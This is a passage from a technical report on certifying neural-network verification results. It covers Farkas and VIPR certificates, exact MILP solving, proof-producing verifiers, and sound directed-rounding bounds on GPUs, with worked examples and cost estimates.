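None of these swaps would expose a mistranslated ONNX file or a mistyped threshold, because both runs would receive the same wrong problem. A 64-bit run is also closer to the real-number model, so its agreement doesn't show that the property holds for a network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

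The best evidence against treating solvers as independent is that MIPVerify gave the same false "safe" verdicts with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, which all use 64-bit arithmetic.

Zombori and colleagues built those networks to cause this error. In an ordinary trained network, a wrong answer may be more likely to come from a bug in one solver, like those in SCIP's presolve, and a solver with different code would probably not repeat it. The results on their disguised networks support this a little. When they spread the huge weight over 20 or 50 layers and used the smallest value they tested, MIPVerify found the counterexample with at least one solver in roughly 1–8% of cases, but with larger values all three solvers were always wrong.

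The reply is fair, but these experiments don't show how often two solvers would share an error on ordinary networks. Until someone measures that, using a second solver is a good way to look for bugs, but it gives little support for claiming a particular error rate.

There is even less evidence on whether changing processors would reveal these errors. In Tsao and Talbot's rerun, requiring α,β-CROWN's CPU and GPU runs to agree would have stopped one of the two false "safe" verdicts, but the other appeared on both processors. Higher precision has also had mixed results. It didn't help α,β-CROWN on the networks that Szász and colleagues designed to exploit the order of additions.

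Replacing the whole verifier would cover more faults, but only if the replacement has its own bounding code. NeuralSAT would have confirmed α,β-CROWN's wrong answers on the average-pooling network because both used auto_LiRPA. PyRAT couldn't settle any of the benchmark's average-pooling instances, so it would have neither confirmed nor contradicted those answers. A project that didn't count a timeout as disagreement would have accepted the false proof.

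Writing a second verifier no longer has to take much work. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to build one called vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, with no incorrect results in the main track. But like α,β-CROWN, it relies on a GPU and Gurobi, so the two verifiers could share faults from either.

A project that swaps any component should compare the computed bounds as well as the verdicts. Suppose an output must stay above zero, and its lower bound is 0.0021 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0004 in 64-bit. Both verdicts are "safe", but the bounds differ by more than four times the 64-bit bound, which is a good reason to investigate before relying on either.

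## Whether a MILP solver's answers can be certified

Comparing two solvers shows only whether their answers match. When a linear program has no solution, a single solver can prove it by returning a short list of numbers. A small program can check these numbers with exact multiplication and addition, however the solver found them. A MILP needs much more proof, because the solver splits it into many linear programs and alters them along the way, and every split and alteration must be proved too.

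### Multipliers that produce a contradiction

Take a single input $x$ between −1 and 1, and let

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x).$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. To prove that $y$ cannot reach 1.1, a verifier can assume $y\ge1.1$ and look for a contradiction.

The sign of $x$ determines which ReLU is active. If $x\ge0$, the second term is zero and $y=x$, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

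$$y-x\le0,\qquad x\le1,\qquad -y\le-1.1.$$

Multiplying each constraint by 1 and adding them cancels both variables and leaves $0\le-0.1$, which is false. If $x\le0$, then $y=-x$, and the constraints become

$$y+x\le0,\qquad -x\le1,\qquad -y\le-1.1.$$

The same multipliers again give $0\le-0.1$. The two cases cover every $x$, so $y$ cannot reach 1.1.

Each set of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. For a system of constraints $Av\le b$, it is a list $\lambda$ with

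$$\lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda^{\top}A=0,\qquad \lambda^{\top}b<0.$$

Nonnegative multipliers cannot reverse an inequality, so any solution $v$ would imply that 0 is at most a negative number. An equation can take a multiplier of either sign because it stands for two opposite inequalities. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem of linear programming, guarantees that every infeasible system has such a list, and a feasible system never has one. When Gurobi wrongly declared the orthogonal-array problems infeasible, no list of multipliers could have passed this check.

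### Absorbing the solver's rounding errors

A floating-point solver seldom returns multipliers of exactly 1. Suppose it returns 0.9999999 for the equation for $y$. In the case $x\ge0$ the sum is now

$$0.9999999\,(y-x)+x-y \;=\; 0.0000001\,(x-y)\;\le\;-0.1.$$

The variables no longer cancel, so a strict checker would reject the certificate. But $x$ is at least 0 in this case, and $y$ is at most 2 by interval arithmetic. The left side therefore cannot fall below −0.0000002, and the contradiction still holds.

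A program can write this repair into the certificate by adding two more constraints, $-x\le0$ and $y\le2$, each with a multiplier of 0.0000001. The sum is then exactly $0\le-0.0999998$. In the case $x\le0$, the constraint $x\le0$ replaces $-x\le0$ and the result is the same.

Neumaier and Shcherbina described this idea in 2004 under the name "safe bounds". The repair shrinks the contradiction by the error in the multipliers times the size of the limits on the variables. If the only known limit on $y$ had been one million, the repair would have subtracted 0.1 and left no contradiction. Neural networks suit the method well because bound propagation gives every neuron a finite limit, though the proof then depends on those limits being correct.

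### From one case to a whole search

A certificate for a whole search needs a proof at every leaf (a case the solver did not split further) and a check that the leaves cover every possibility. It also has to justify every extra constraint the solver added and every simplification presolve made.

The standard format for this is VIPR, which Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) introduced in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*. A VIPR file lists the original constraints, any solution found and the claim to prove, followed by a sequence of derived constraints. Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, describes the four rules for deriving them:

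- A linear combination adds up earlier constraints with multipliers, as above.
- Rounding tightens a constraint whose variables and coefficients are all integers. If $a_1+a_2\le1.5$, then $a_1+a_2\le1$.
- An assumption opens a case, such as $a_1\le0$.
- An "unsplit" joins two cases that cover every integer, such as $a_1\le0$ and $a_1\ge1$, and removes both assumptions.

The two-input network from the start of the report shows how they fit together. Its output is $y=h_1+h_2$, and the binary variables $a_1$ and $a_2$ record which neurons are active. The verifier assumes $y\ge2.5$ and looks for a contradiction.

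| Line | Rule | Result | Assumptions it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumption | $a_1\le0$ | 1 |
| 2 | Linear combination | $0\le-0.5$ | 1 |
| 3 | Assumption | $a_1\ge1$ | 3 |
| 4 | Assumption | $a_2\le0$ | 4 |
| 5 | Linear combination | $0\le-0.5$ | 4 |
| 6 | Assumption | $a_2\ge1$ | 6 |
| 7 | Linear combination | $0\le-0.5$ | 3 and 6 |
| 8 | Unsplit of 5 and 7 | $0\le-0.5$ | 3 |
| 9 | Unsplit of 2 and 8 | $0\le-0.5$ | None |

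In line 2, for example, $h_1\le2a_1\le0$ and $h_2\le2a_2\le2$, so $y$ is at most 2, which contradicts $y\ge2.5$ by a margin of 0.5. The checker accepts the proof only if the last line depends on no assumptions. If the solver had skipped the case $a_2\ge1$, line 8 could not be derived and the checker would reject the proof.

Solvers also add cuts, which are constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any valid one. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (Eifler and Gleixner, 2023) breaks Gomory mixed integer cuts, an important family, down into VIPR's elementary steps. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) does the same for tighter variable limits that the solver finds during the search.

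VIPR takes the original constraints as given, so it does not detect errors made in encoding the neural network. If a bug in bound propagation had turned $h_1\le2a_1$ into $h_1\le1.9a_1$, the certificate would be valid, but for the wrong problem. A complete certificate therefore has to prove the neuron limits as well. The proof is easy in this example, since adding $x_1\le1$ and $x_2\le1$ gives $z_1\le2$, and no combination of the input limits gives $z_1\le1.9$.

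### Exact solving in SCIP

SCIP has had an exact mode since version 10.0, which Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) describe in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*. This mode uses no tolerances, reads every coefficient as an exact fraction, and can write a VIPR certificate. Single-precision network weights are binary fractions, so an encoding can represent them exactly, as long as the program that writes the input file doesn't drop any digits.

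Solving every linear program in exact rational arithmetic would be very slow, so SCIP solves most of them in floating-point arithmetic and then repairs the multipliers. One repair method uses variable limits, as above. SCIP calls an exact linear programming solver when the repair fails and at certain other points, such as when a bound is near the value needed to close a case.

Hojny and colleagues compared exact SCIP with two floating-point versions on a standard collection of general optimization problems. They ran each problem three times with a two-hour limit. At least one version succeeded in 350 runs, and all three succeeded in 153.

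| Version of SCIP | Runs solved, of 350 | Average time on the 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s |
| Floating point, with only the features available in exact mode | 235 | 223 s |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 118 s |

Exact mode was about seven times slower than the default on problems both could solve, and it solved fewer than half as many. Part of the slowdown comes from missing features rather than exact arithmetic, so it may shrink as developers add them. Writing and checking the certificate takes extra time, but no more than the solving itself, according to Hojny and colleagues.

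Presolve is the main step that certificates do not cover. SCIP can perform it in exact arithmetic, but VIPR cannot express the steps, so the certificate covers only the simplified problem. A separate method can certify presolve for problems with only binary variables and integer data, which excludes ReLU encodings because neuron values are continuous. A project could turn presolve off, but the search would be slower. *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* proposes rules that would also cover presolve for problems with continuous variables.

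Certificates can also become very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) used exact SCIP to prove one case of Chvátal's conjecture, an open problem about families of sets. Exact SCIP had already solved this case in about 5.2 days, but without writing a certificate, which would have exceeded a terabyte. Looney and colleagues used the problem's symmetries to divide it into parts before solving it. The resulting 38 certificates totalled 14 gigabytes and took 1,970 seconds of processor time to check.

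They divided the problem into cases themselves, so the certificates don't cover that step. They proved on paper that their method loses no cases, but an error in the program that applies it could still leave one out. A neural network verifier that splits only on whether neurons are active has an easier task, because the checker can confirm directly that the cases cover everything.

### What Gurobi exports

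Gurobi supplies multipliers for an infeasible linear program if the user asks for them before solving. According to Gurobi's *Linear Constraint Attributes*, the multipliers combine the constraints into one inequality, $\bar a^{\top}x\le\bar b$. The inequality proves infeasibility because the smallest value of its left side within the variables' bounds exceeds $\bar b$.

In the example, suppose the linear program for $x\ge0$ has the limits $0\le x\le1$ and the constraints $y-x=0$ and $y\ge1.1$. Multiplying these constraints by 1 and −1 and adding them gives $-x\le-1.1$. The left side can't go below −1, so this inequality fails by at least 0.1. Gurobi reports this margin too, but a checker should recompute it exactly.

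For a feasible linear program, Gurobi returns dual values, which are multipliers that prove a bound on the objective. MIPVerify uses linear programs to bound the input to each neuron, so it could use dual values to justify those bounds.

Gurobi exports no such proof for a MILP. It can identify a small set of conflicting constraints, which helps a modeller find a mistake, but confirming the conflict may take another search. In Gurobi's *Dual values of MIP*, a user asks for the linear programs solved during the search, and a staff member replies that there is no way to get them, probably because this would reveal too much of the engine. An older forum reply from Gurobi also rules out extracting the cuts. A VIPR certificate for Gurobi's own search is therefore impossible without the company's help.

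### Letting the verifier do the branching

A verifier can avoid this obstacle by running its own branch and bound and calling Gurobi only for the linear programs. Gurobi's staff suggested this to a user who wanted a copy of each linear program, in *Getting LP sub-problems from a simple LP-based branch and bound*.

Szeider's tool Vorc works this way. For each case, Vorc calls Gurobi to solve the linear program, then converts the floating-point multipliers into simple fractions, so that 0.333333333 becomes 1/3. It uses the variable limits to correct any remaining error and checks the step exactly before recording it. If the check fails, Vorc tries again with larger denominators, from one million up to $10^{18}$. Most cases succeed on the first attempt.

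Szeider compared Vorc with exact SCIP on generated problems and on 223 from the standard collection. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Vorc's certificate | SCIP's certificate | Vorc's time | SCIP's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover, size 100 (average) | 2.5 MB | 167.6 MB | 11.5 s | 168 s |
| Knapsack with 15 constraints, size 100 (average) | 60.9 MB | 96.2 MB | 77.4 s | 31.8 s |
| rmatr100-p10 | 43.5 MB | 2.7 GB | 324 s | 775 s |
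| markshare_4_0 | 1,007 MB | 4.8 GB | 3,127 s | 602 s |
| neos859080 (infeasible) | 2.4 MB | None | 4.7 s | Over 3,600 s |

Vorc's certificates were about 14 times smaller than SCIP's on average for the 69 generated problems that both tools certified. On the standard collection, Vorc certified 21 problems within an hour and SCIP certified 33, with only seven in common. Vorc uses neither cuts nor presolve during its own search, which probably explains many of its failures.

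Vorc's size advantage shrank as the constraints became denser. Fully connected layers are dense because each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so network certificates might gain less. But networks suit Vorc in that a safety proof only has to show infeasibility, so Vorc would not need an exact solution with continuous variables, which Szeider found difficult to obtain.

MIPVerify's developers could adopt this design by replacing the call to Gurobi's MILP solver with a loop that branches on the binary variables. They would lose Gurobi's presolve, cuts and choice of branching variable, which account for much of its speed. In return, neither a bug in Gurobi nor a tolerance could produce a false "safe" verdict.

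### Marabou's proofs

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) enabled Marabou to produce proofs for neural networks directly. As Marabou searches, it builds a tree with a branch for each decision about whether a ReLU is active and a Farkas certificate at each leaf. Whenever it derives a tighter bound for a neuron, it stores the multipliers that justify that bound. The proof therefore covers bounds found during the search, whereas a VIPR certificate would take them as given if they were part of the original encoding.

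In tests on networks for airborne collision avoidance, proof production succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time. Some certificates were wrong, probably because of numerical instability, although their verdicts were correct. A strict checker would have left those properties unproved.

The 2022 version did not cover preprocessing, which Marabou runs before it starts recording the proof. A preprocessing error could therefore remove a counterexample without appearing in the certificate. Wu and colleagues also note that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features, so a project that wants proofs may have to give up speed or support for some layer types.

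Marabou checks each proof itself when it concludes that a property holds. This helps find bugs, but the checker runs in the same process as the search.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a separate checker written in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover that can also run programs. The checker reads Marabou's proof from a file and uses unlimited-precision arithmetic. Running it inside Imandra is slow, so its developers extract an OCaml version that keeps the exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds theorems about the checker, including one that a valid set of multipliers rules out a solution.

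Exact arithmetic makes this checker slower than one that uses floating-point numbers, and large proofs slow it further. This makes it particularly useful to delete unused facts, as Isac and colleagues do.

### Checkers with a machine-checked proof

A checker for Farkas certificates can be very short. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives one that tests whether no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel in the weighted sum of the constraints, and the right side of that sum is below zero. Most of the work in a real checker is reading files, tracking cases and handling large fractions.

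VIPR has a checker written in C++ and another that its developers proved correct in the theorem prover HOL4. The verified checker uses CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has also been proved correct, so users need not trust an unverified compiler. Szeider used the C++ checker and suggested a verified one as an improvement, but Hojny and colleagues list the CakeML version as already available.

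A verified checker is reliable only if its definition of a valid certificate is correct. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote VIPR's rules as logical formulas and found ambiguities in the specification. They verified their version in the tool Why3 but left extracting a usable checker to future work. If two checkers resolve such an ambiguity differently, one could accept a certificate that the other rejects, so a project should settle the rules before qualifying either.

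*TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in the theorem prover Lean. It treats outside solvers as untrusted and checks the bounds or certificates they export against the same network definition. This reduces the risk of certifying a different network from the one in the theorem.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects network properties to proofs about whole systems. In one example, a neural network with two inputs steers a car in a crosswind. Marabou verifies a limit on the network's output, and a theorem prover uses that limit to show that the car never leaves the road. The paper's software, Vehicle, can export the specification to four provers, including Imandra. Combining Vehicle with the Imandra checker would be a natural way to stop the safety argument from relying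 on Marabou's arithmetic.

Philipp's checkers are the clearest example of AI-written verification code in this area, although their tests with z3, clingo and SAT solvers cover logical problems rather than neural networks. AI-written checkers should also suit Farkas certificates because the rules for checking them are short. In 2025, Hojny and colleagues considered it impossible to formally prove SCIP itself correct, though AI may change that.

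### The rational-certificate proposals

Gokavarapu's December 2025 paper combines these ideas into a design for neural network verification. Besides Farkas certificates, it defines entailment certificates, which use multipliers to prove a new constraint, such as a bound on a neuron. It also proves that an infeasible linear program with $d$ variables always has a certificate with at most $d+1$ nonzero multipliers. This limits how large each leaf's proof needs to be, although a solver may return a longer one.

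A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes how a verifier could reuse proofs across cases. Suppose the linear constraints are infeasible whenever neurons 3 and 8 are both active. The verifier can store that fact with its multipliers and skip every later case in which both are active, as long as the proof used only constraints that also hold in those cases.

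Neither proposal reports tests on real networks. The first gives small worked examples, and the second outlines an experiment with VNN-COMP benchmarks but gives no results. The designs are credible because the mathematics is standard and the checking rules are sound. However, neither proposal establishes how many cases a real proof would contain or how long its fractions would become, and whether a certificate is practical depends largely on both.

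### How large a network can be

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, and checking one leaf uses each weight about once. By a rough calculation, checking 100,000 leaves would take between 22 minutes and 3.6 hours on one processor core if an exact multiplication takes between one and ten microseconds. The encoding has about 610 variables, so Gokavarapu's limit allows about 611 multipliers per leaf. If each multiplier takes 20 characters, the 100,000 leaves would fill about 1.2 gigabytes, similar to Vorc's largest certificate in the table above.

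Both figures are manageable for a certification project, and experiments with Marabou on collision-avoidance networks support them. Certification is therefore practical for controllers with up to a few hundred ReLU neurons, if the ordinary proof finishes in reasonable time.

Exact solving soon becomes difficult as networks grow. It slowed SCIP by a factor of 7 to 11. The same slowdown on the full MILP encoding of Liao and colleagues' 500-neuron digit classifier would raise the average time per image from 6,100 seconds to between 12 and 18 hours. Networks with a few thousand neurons may still be feasible if developers train them to be easy to verify or if the input region is small, because difficulty depends more on the number of cases than on the number of neurons.

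For a network with two million weights, checking 100,000 leaves would take between 2 and 23 days on one core. The work could be split across many cores, since each leaf is a separate calculation. Producing the certificates is harder because Gurobi or another solver would have to solve a very large linear program for every leaf. α,β-CROWN avoids those linear programs, so a MILP certificate would not cover its proofs.

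## Whether GPU-computed bounds can be made sound or recomputed

α,β-CROWN's proofs rest on bounds that PyTorch computes with matrix products, usually on a GPU. A developer could make those bounds trustworthy by rounding safely throughout the calculation. Alternatively, the verifier could search with PyTorch as it does now, and a separate program could recompute the bounds that the final proof needs.

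### Directed rounding on one neuron

Imagine a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits, and a neuron

$$z=1.27\,x_1-0.384\,x_2,\qquad x_1\in[0.5,\,1.12],\quad x_2\in[0.212,\,0.9].$$

The largest $z$ comes from the largest $x_1$ and the smallest $x_2$:

| Step | Exact | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.27\times1.12$ | 1.4224 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| $-0.384\times0.212$ | −0.081408 | −0.0814 | −0.0814 |
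| Sum | 1.340992 | 1.34 | 1.35 |

If the property is $z\le1.34$, ordinary rounding "proves" it even though it is false. Rounding up gives 1.35, which leaves the property undecided. For the lower limit, the program rounds down at each step and gets 0.289, just below the exact value of 0.2894.

Single precision works the same way with 24 binary digits, so each step widens the interval far less. On NVIDIA's GPUs, CUDA has versions of addition and multiplication that round up or down. PyTorch doesn't offer them, so a developer who wants directed rounding on a GPU has to write the matrix routines.

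### GPUPoly's own matrix routines

Serre and colleagues made GPU-computed bounds sound in GPUPoly, the GPU part of ERAN. GPUPoly bounds each neuron above and below by linear expressions in the neurons of the previous layer. To compute a neuron's numerical bounds, it substitutes these expressions layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Each substitution is a matrix product, which cuBLAS would normally compute.

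Rounding makes coefficients inexact, so GPUPoly stores each one as an interval. Each multiply-add must round the lower end down and the upper end up. Standard matrix libraries have no such operation, so Serre and colleagues wrote their own, using NVIDIA's CUTLASS templates to divide large matrices into blocks. Intervals double the memory GPUPoly needs and more than double its floating-point operations.

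GPUPoly is still fast. On a handwritten-digit network with six layers of 500 neurons, it took about 9 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.3 seconds for a CPU program using the same method. It also proved robustness for a 34-layer network with nearly a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds.

The number format matters more than these speeds suggest. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ran GPUPoly in both formats on networks with eight to twelve hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust:

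| Network | GPUPoly in double precision | GPUPoly in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.00% |

In single precision, the outward rounding accumulates through the substitutions, and on four of the five networks the intervals become too wide to prove robustness for more than a tiny fraction of the images. In double precision, GPUPoly's allowance for rounding in the running network did not change any verdict. A developer adding directed rounding to a GPU verifier should therefore plan to use double precision, even if the network runs in single precision.

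GPUPoly's allowance is also meant to cover any order of additions in the running network, but that claim needs caution because all four ERAN analyses missed the hardest of the order-dependent networks described earlier. GPUPoly also has no search. As Tsao and Talbot note, verifiers of this kind usually call a MILP solver when they need completeness, which reintroduces the solver's rounding.

### PyRAT on the CPU and JET on the GPU

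PyRAT has a search, but its sound mode runs only on the CPU and is slow. In the SAT-ReLU rerun, it settled one of nine instances, and its answer was correct. Tsao and Talbot attribute the slowness to repeatedly switching the processor's rounding mode. A program can avoid most of the switching by always rounding up, since rounding $-x$ up and then changing the sign rounds $x$ down. Some of the slowness therefore comes from the implementation rather than from sound arithmetic.

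Tsao and Talbot built JET to get sound rounding and a complete search on a GPU without PyTorch or a MILP solver. It extends Turbo, a GPU solver for problems with integer variables. JET breaks the network into constraints with at most three variables each, such as $x=y+z$, and uses each constraint to bound any of its variables from the others. For example, bounds on $x$ and $z$ give bounds on $y$.

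This can be surprisingly strong. In the two-input network from the start of the report, ordinary interval arithmetic gave $y\le4$, too weak to prove $y\le2.5$. JET's method assumes a violation, $y\ge2.5$, and works backwards as well:

1. Since $y=h_1+h_2$ and neither term exceeds 2, both must be at least 0.5. Both neurons are therefore active, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are also at least 0.5.
2. From $z_2=x_1-x_2\ge0.5$ and $x_1\le1$ it follows that $x_2\le0.5$. In the same way, $z_1=x_1+x_2\ge0.5$ gives $x_2\ge-0.5$.
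3. With these limits $z_1$ and $z_2$ can't exceed 1.5, so each of $h_1$ and $h_2$ must now be at least 1.
4. Repeating step 2 with 1 in place of 0.5 leaves only $x_2=0$. Then $z_1$ and $z_2$ are at most 1 and $y\le2$, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof needs no splitting. When propagation isn't enough, JET halves the range of an input and repeats. It also runs the network at the middle of each box to check whether that point is a counterexample. If any boxes are still undecided at a width of $10^{-6}$, it returns "unknown".

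JET gave no wrong answers on the nine SAT-ReLU instances, but it settled only two, both by finding counterexamples. It timed out on all six larger instances and on the one small instance where the property was true, so it completed no safety proofs. Tsao and Talbot suggest two causes. The number of small constraints grows quickly, since a neuron with 500 inputs needs about a thousand. Intervals also discard dependencies between neurons, which the backward steps only partly recover. JET shows that a sound search can run on a GPU, but it can't yet replace α,β-CROWN.

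### Widening an ordinary matrix product

A verifier can also keep the standard library and widen its results. If a program rounds to nearest and adds $n$ products in any order, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

$$\gamma_n\sum_i|w_ix_i|,\qquad \gamma_n=(1+u)^n-1,$$

apart from a minute allowance for numbers close to zero. Here $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-53}$ in double. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 50, the widening is about 0.003 in single precision and $6\times10^{-12}$ in double. The verifier needs a second matrix product to compute the sum of absolute values, so the cost is again roughly double.

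*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026), a medical modelling paper, uses this idea in a fast checker for its own certificates. According to the paper, the bounds hold only if the library uses double precision with rounding to nearest, does not replace very small numbers with zero, and avoids algorithms such as Strassen's, which save multiplications by adding terms together first. The checker adds about 600 lines of trusted code and reproduced the bounds of a slower 256-bit checker on one certificate.

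The same conditions would rule out TF32 and Winograd convolutions in α,β-CROWN. The developer would also have to widen the bounds at every step, which is easy to get wrong. *GEAR* (2026), a GPU solver for nonlinear optimization problems, adds error margins when it turns its linear bounds into numbers. But it computes the linear approximations of each operation in ordinary double precision, so an error there could still make a final bound slightly wrong.

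Even perfect widening depends on the library working as documented. If a defective cuBLAS routine drops a term, the error can be far larger than the allowance.

### Why any admissible slopes give a valid bound

Recomputation avoids that assumption. Most of α,β-CROWN's computation is a search for good values of the slopes $\alpha$ and the multipliers $\beta$. Bad values make the bound weaker but can't make it false, provided they satisfy a few simple conditions and the program that evaluates the bound is correct.

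The slopes replace each ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for every }\alpha\in[0,1].$$

The left inequality holds because $\alpha z$ is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most 0 when $z$ is negative. For example, a network could have one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and output $y=\max(0,x)+0.5$, where the property to prove is $y>0$. Replacing the ReLU with $\alpha x$ gives $y\ge0.5-\alpha$. This bound is 0.5, the true minimum, when $\alpha=0$, but falls to −0.5 when $\alpha=1$, which is still correct but too loose to prove the property.

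The multipliers bring in what the verifier assumed when it split a neuron. Suppose a branch assumes that the neuron above is active, so $x\ge0$ and $y=x+0.5$. Minimizing this over the original range gives −0.5, because the calculation ignores the assumption. For any $\beta\ge0$, subtracting $\beta x$ can only lower the expression within the branch, so

$$y\;\ge\;x+0.5-\beta x\;\ge\;0.5-|1-\beta|.$$

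The best choice is $\beta=1$, which gives 0.5. If the GPU returns 0.9, the bound is 0.4 and the proof still works. If a faulty driver returns 3, the bound is −1.5 and the checker rejects the branch. No $\beta \ge 0$ gives a bound above the true minimum of 0.5. In a one-input network the verifier could shrink the range of $x$ instead, but a condition on a neuron deep in a network rarely translates into a smaller input box.

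The same holds for networks with many layers. A checker would start with the output, replace each ReLU by one of its lines, apply the split conditions, and continue back to the inputs, where it would choose the worst end of each input's range. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies this evidence from α,β-CROWN as a dual certificate for each branch and a set of branches that covers the whole region.

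Gokavarapu describes a checker for dual certificates that requires the multipliers to reproduce the target expression exactly. Rounded GPU values would usually fail that test. A checker that computes the coefficients itself from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ does not need them to match a target expression, so it can accept imprecise values, although the resulting bound is slightly weaker.

### What the checker must recompute

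The upper line depends on $l$ and $u$, so the checker can't take those limits from the GPU. If the true range is −2 to 2 but the GPU reports an upper limit of 1.9, the line is only about 1.95 at $z=2$, which is below the neuron's output of 2. The checker must therefore bound every hidden neuron whose limits the proof uses, layer by layer, before it bounds the output.

The checker can correct for rounding in the line itself simply by raising the line slightly until it lies on or above ReLU at both ends of the range. Because ReLU is convex, the line then lies on or above it everywhere in between.

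The checker also has to confirm that the branches cover the whole region, that every slope lies between 0 and 1, and that no multiplier is negative. If α,β-CROWN used a MILP solver to tighten a limit or add a constraint, the checker would need a separate proof of that step or would have to check the bound without that step's result.

### The work for 100,000 branches

Bounding the output of one branch takes about as many multiplications as running the network once, or twice as many with intervals. The estimates below assume that one CPU core does a billion directed-rounding multiplications per second, and that multiplying exact fractions takes 1 to 10 microseconds, as in the previous section. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the digit network is the one with six layers of 500.

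| Calculation | Directed rounding | Exact fractions |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: output bounds for 100,000 branches | 2.6 seconds | 22 minutes to 3.6 hours |
| ACAS Xu: limits on all hidden neurons, once | 8 milliseconds | 4 to 39 seconds |
| ACAS Xu: limits on all hidden neurons, for 100,000 input boxes | 13 minutes | 4.5 to 45 days |
| Digit network: output bounds for 100,000 branches | 5.5 minutes | 2 to 19 days |
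| Digit network: limits on all hidden neurons, once | 12 seconds | 1.7 to 17 hours |

Bounds that hold for the whole region also hold in every branch, so a verifier that splits on neurons needs to compute them only once. These bounds may be looser than the ones the search used, and some branches would then fail the check. Splitting on inputs, as α,β-CROWN does in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), calls for new bounds in each box, since much of the benefit of splitting comes from tightening them.

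A GPU can hold tens of thousands of boxes at once, so a long search may produce millions. For ACAS Xu, recomputing the limits and output bounds for ten million boxes would take about 22 hours on one core, or under an hour and a half on sixteen. The checker needs fewer evaluations than the search because it evaluates each finished branch once, while the search evaluates a branch repeatedly as it adjusts the slopes and also works on branches that it later splits.

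Convolutional networks need more time than their weight count suggests, because a convolution uses each weight at many positions. If one run of the network takes 100 million multiplications, computing the output bounds for 100,000 branches would take about 5.6 hours on one core.

Storing the slopes takes little space. One four-byte slope per neuron comes to 120 megabytes for 100,000 ACAS Xu branches and 1.2 gigabytes for the digit network. Slopes for the hidden neurons' own bounds would add to this, unless the checker chose them by a fixed rule.

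Directed rounding is the better choice for anything larger than a small controller, and Murray's work gives some practical support to the estimate. For one CIFAR-10 network, calculating how much each layer can stretch its input took tens of hours in exact fractions and 19.5 seconds in double precision with a tracked error bound. The results agreed to about ten digits.

Another option is to use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the decimal point. They give identical results on every machine as long as nothing overflows. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) derives an error bound for fixed-point propagation that holds for any slopes between 0 and 1, so a checker could use it with slopes from a GPU.

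The most likely practical problem is a narrow margin. If the GPU's bound for a branch passed the threshold by only 0.0000001, the recomputed bound may fall short. Requiring a margin of 0.0001 during the search would prevent most of these failures. For the rest, the checker could return the branch to the GPU for more splitting.

### How much of this exists

No published tool appears to recompute α,β-CROWN's final bounds soundly from its stored slopes and multipliers, so the checker described here is a proposal.

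The closest work on neural networks is *TorchLean*, which has a version of CROWN's bound propagation in Lean, including a backward pass from the output. Its developers are still working on a full Lean version of α,β-CROWN's optimization and search. A checker wouldn't need the optimization or the search, because both can stay in PyTorch.

*GEAR* already applies the principle to other optimization problems. It collects multipliers from several sources, including a GPU method and a CPU solver, and sends them to one routine that evaluates the resulting bound with outward rounding. That routine still assumes that errors in the mathematical library are negligible, and it is part of the solver rather than an independent checker.

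A small team could reasonably build a first version of the checker for fully connected ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN's source is public, the network and property formats are standard, and the checker needs little more than directed-rounding matrix products and a record of the splits. The team would also have to modify α,β-CROWN to save its slopes and multipliers for each finished branch, which may slow the search because the data must be copied off the GPU.

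### Bounds on the network as executed

A recomputed bound applies to the real-number model, but the deployed network also rounds. Research in 2025 and 2026 has begun to bound this rounding error for every input in a region.

Murray's method builds on a quick robustness test that uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ to limit how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead at an image is more than $L\varepsilon$, no input change of size up to $\varepsilon$ can alter the classification. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a program for this test and proved it correct in the program verifier Dafny. Their proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

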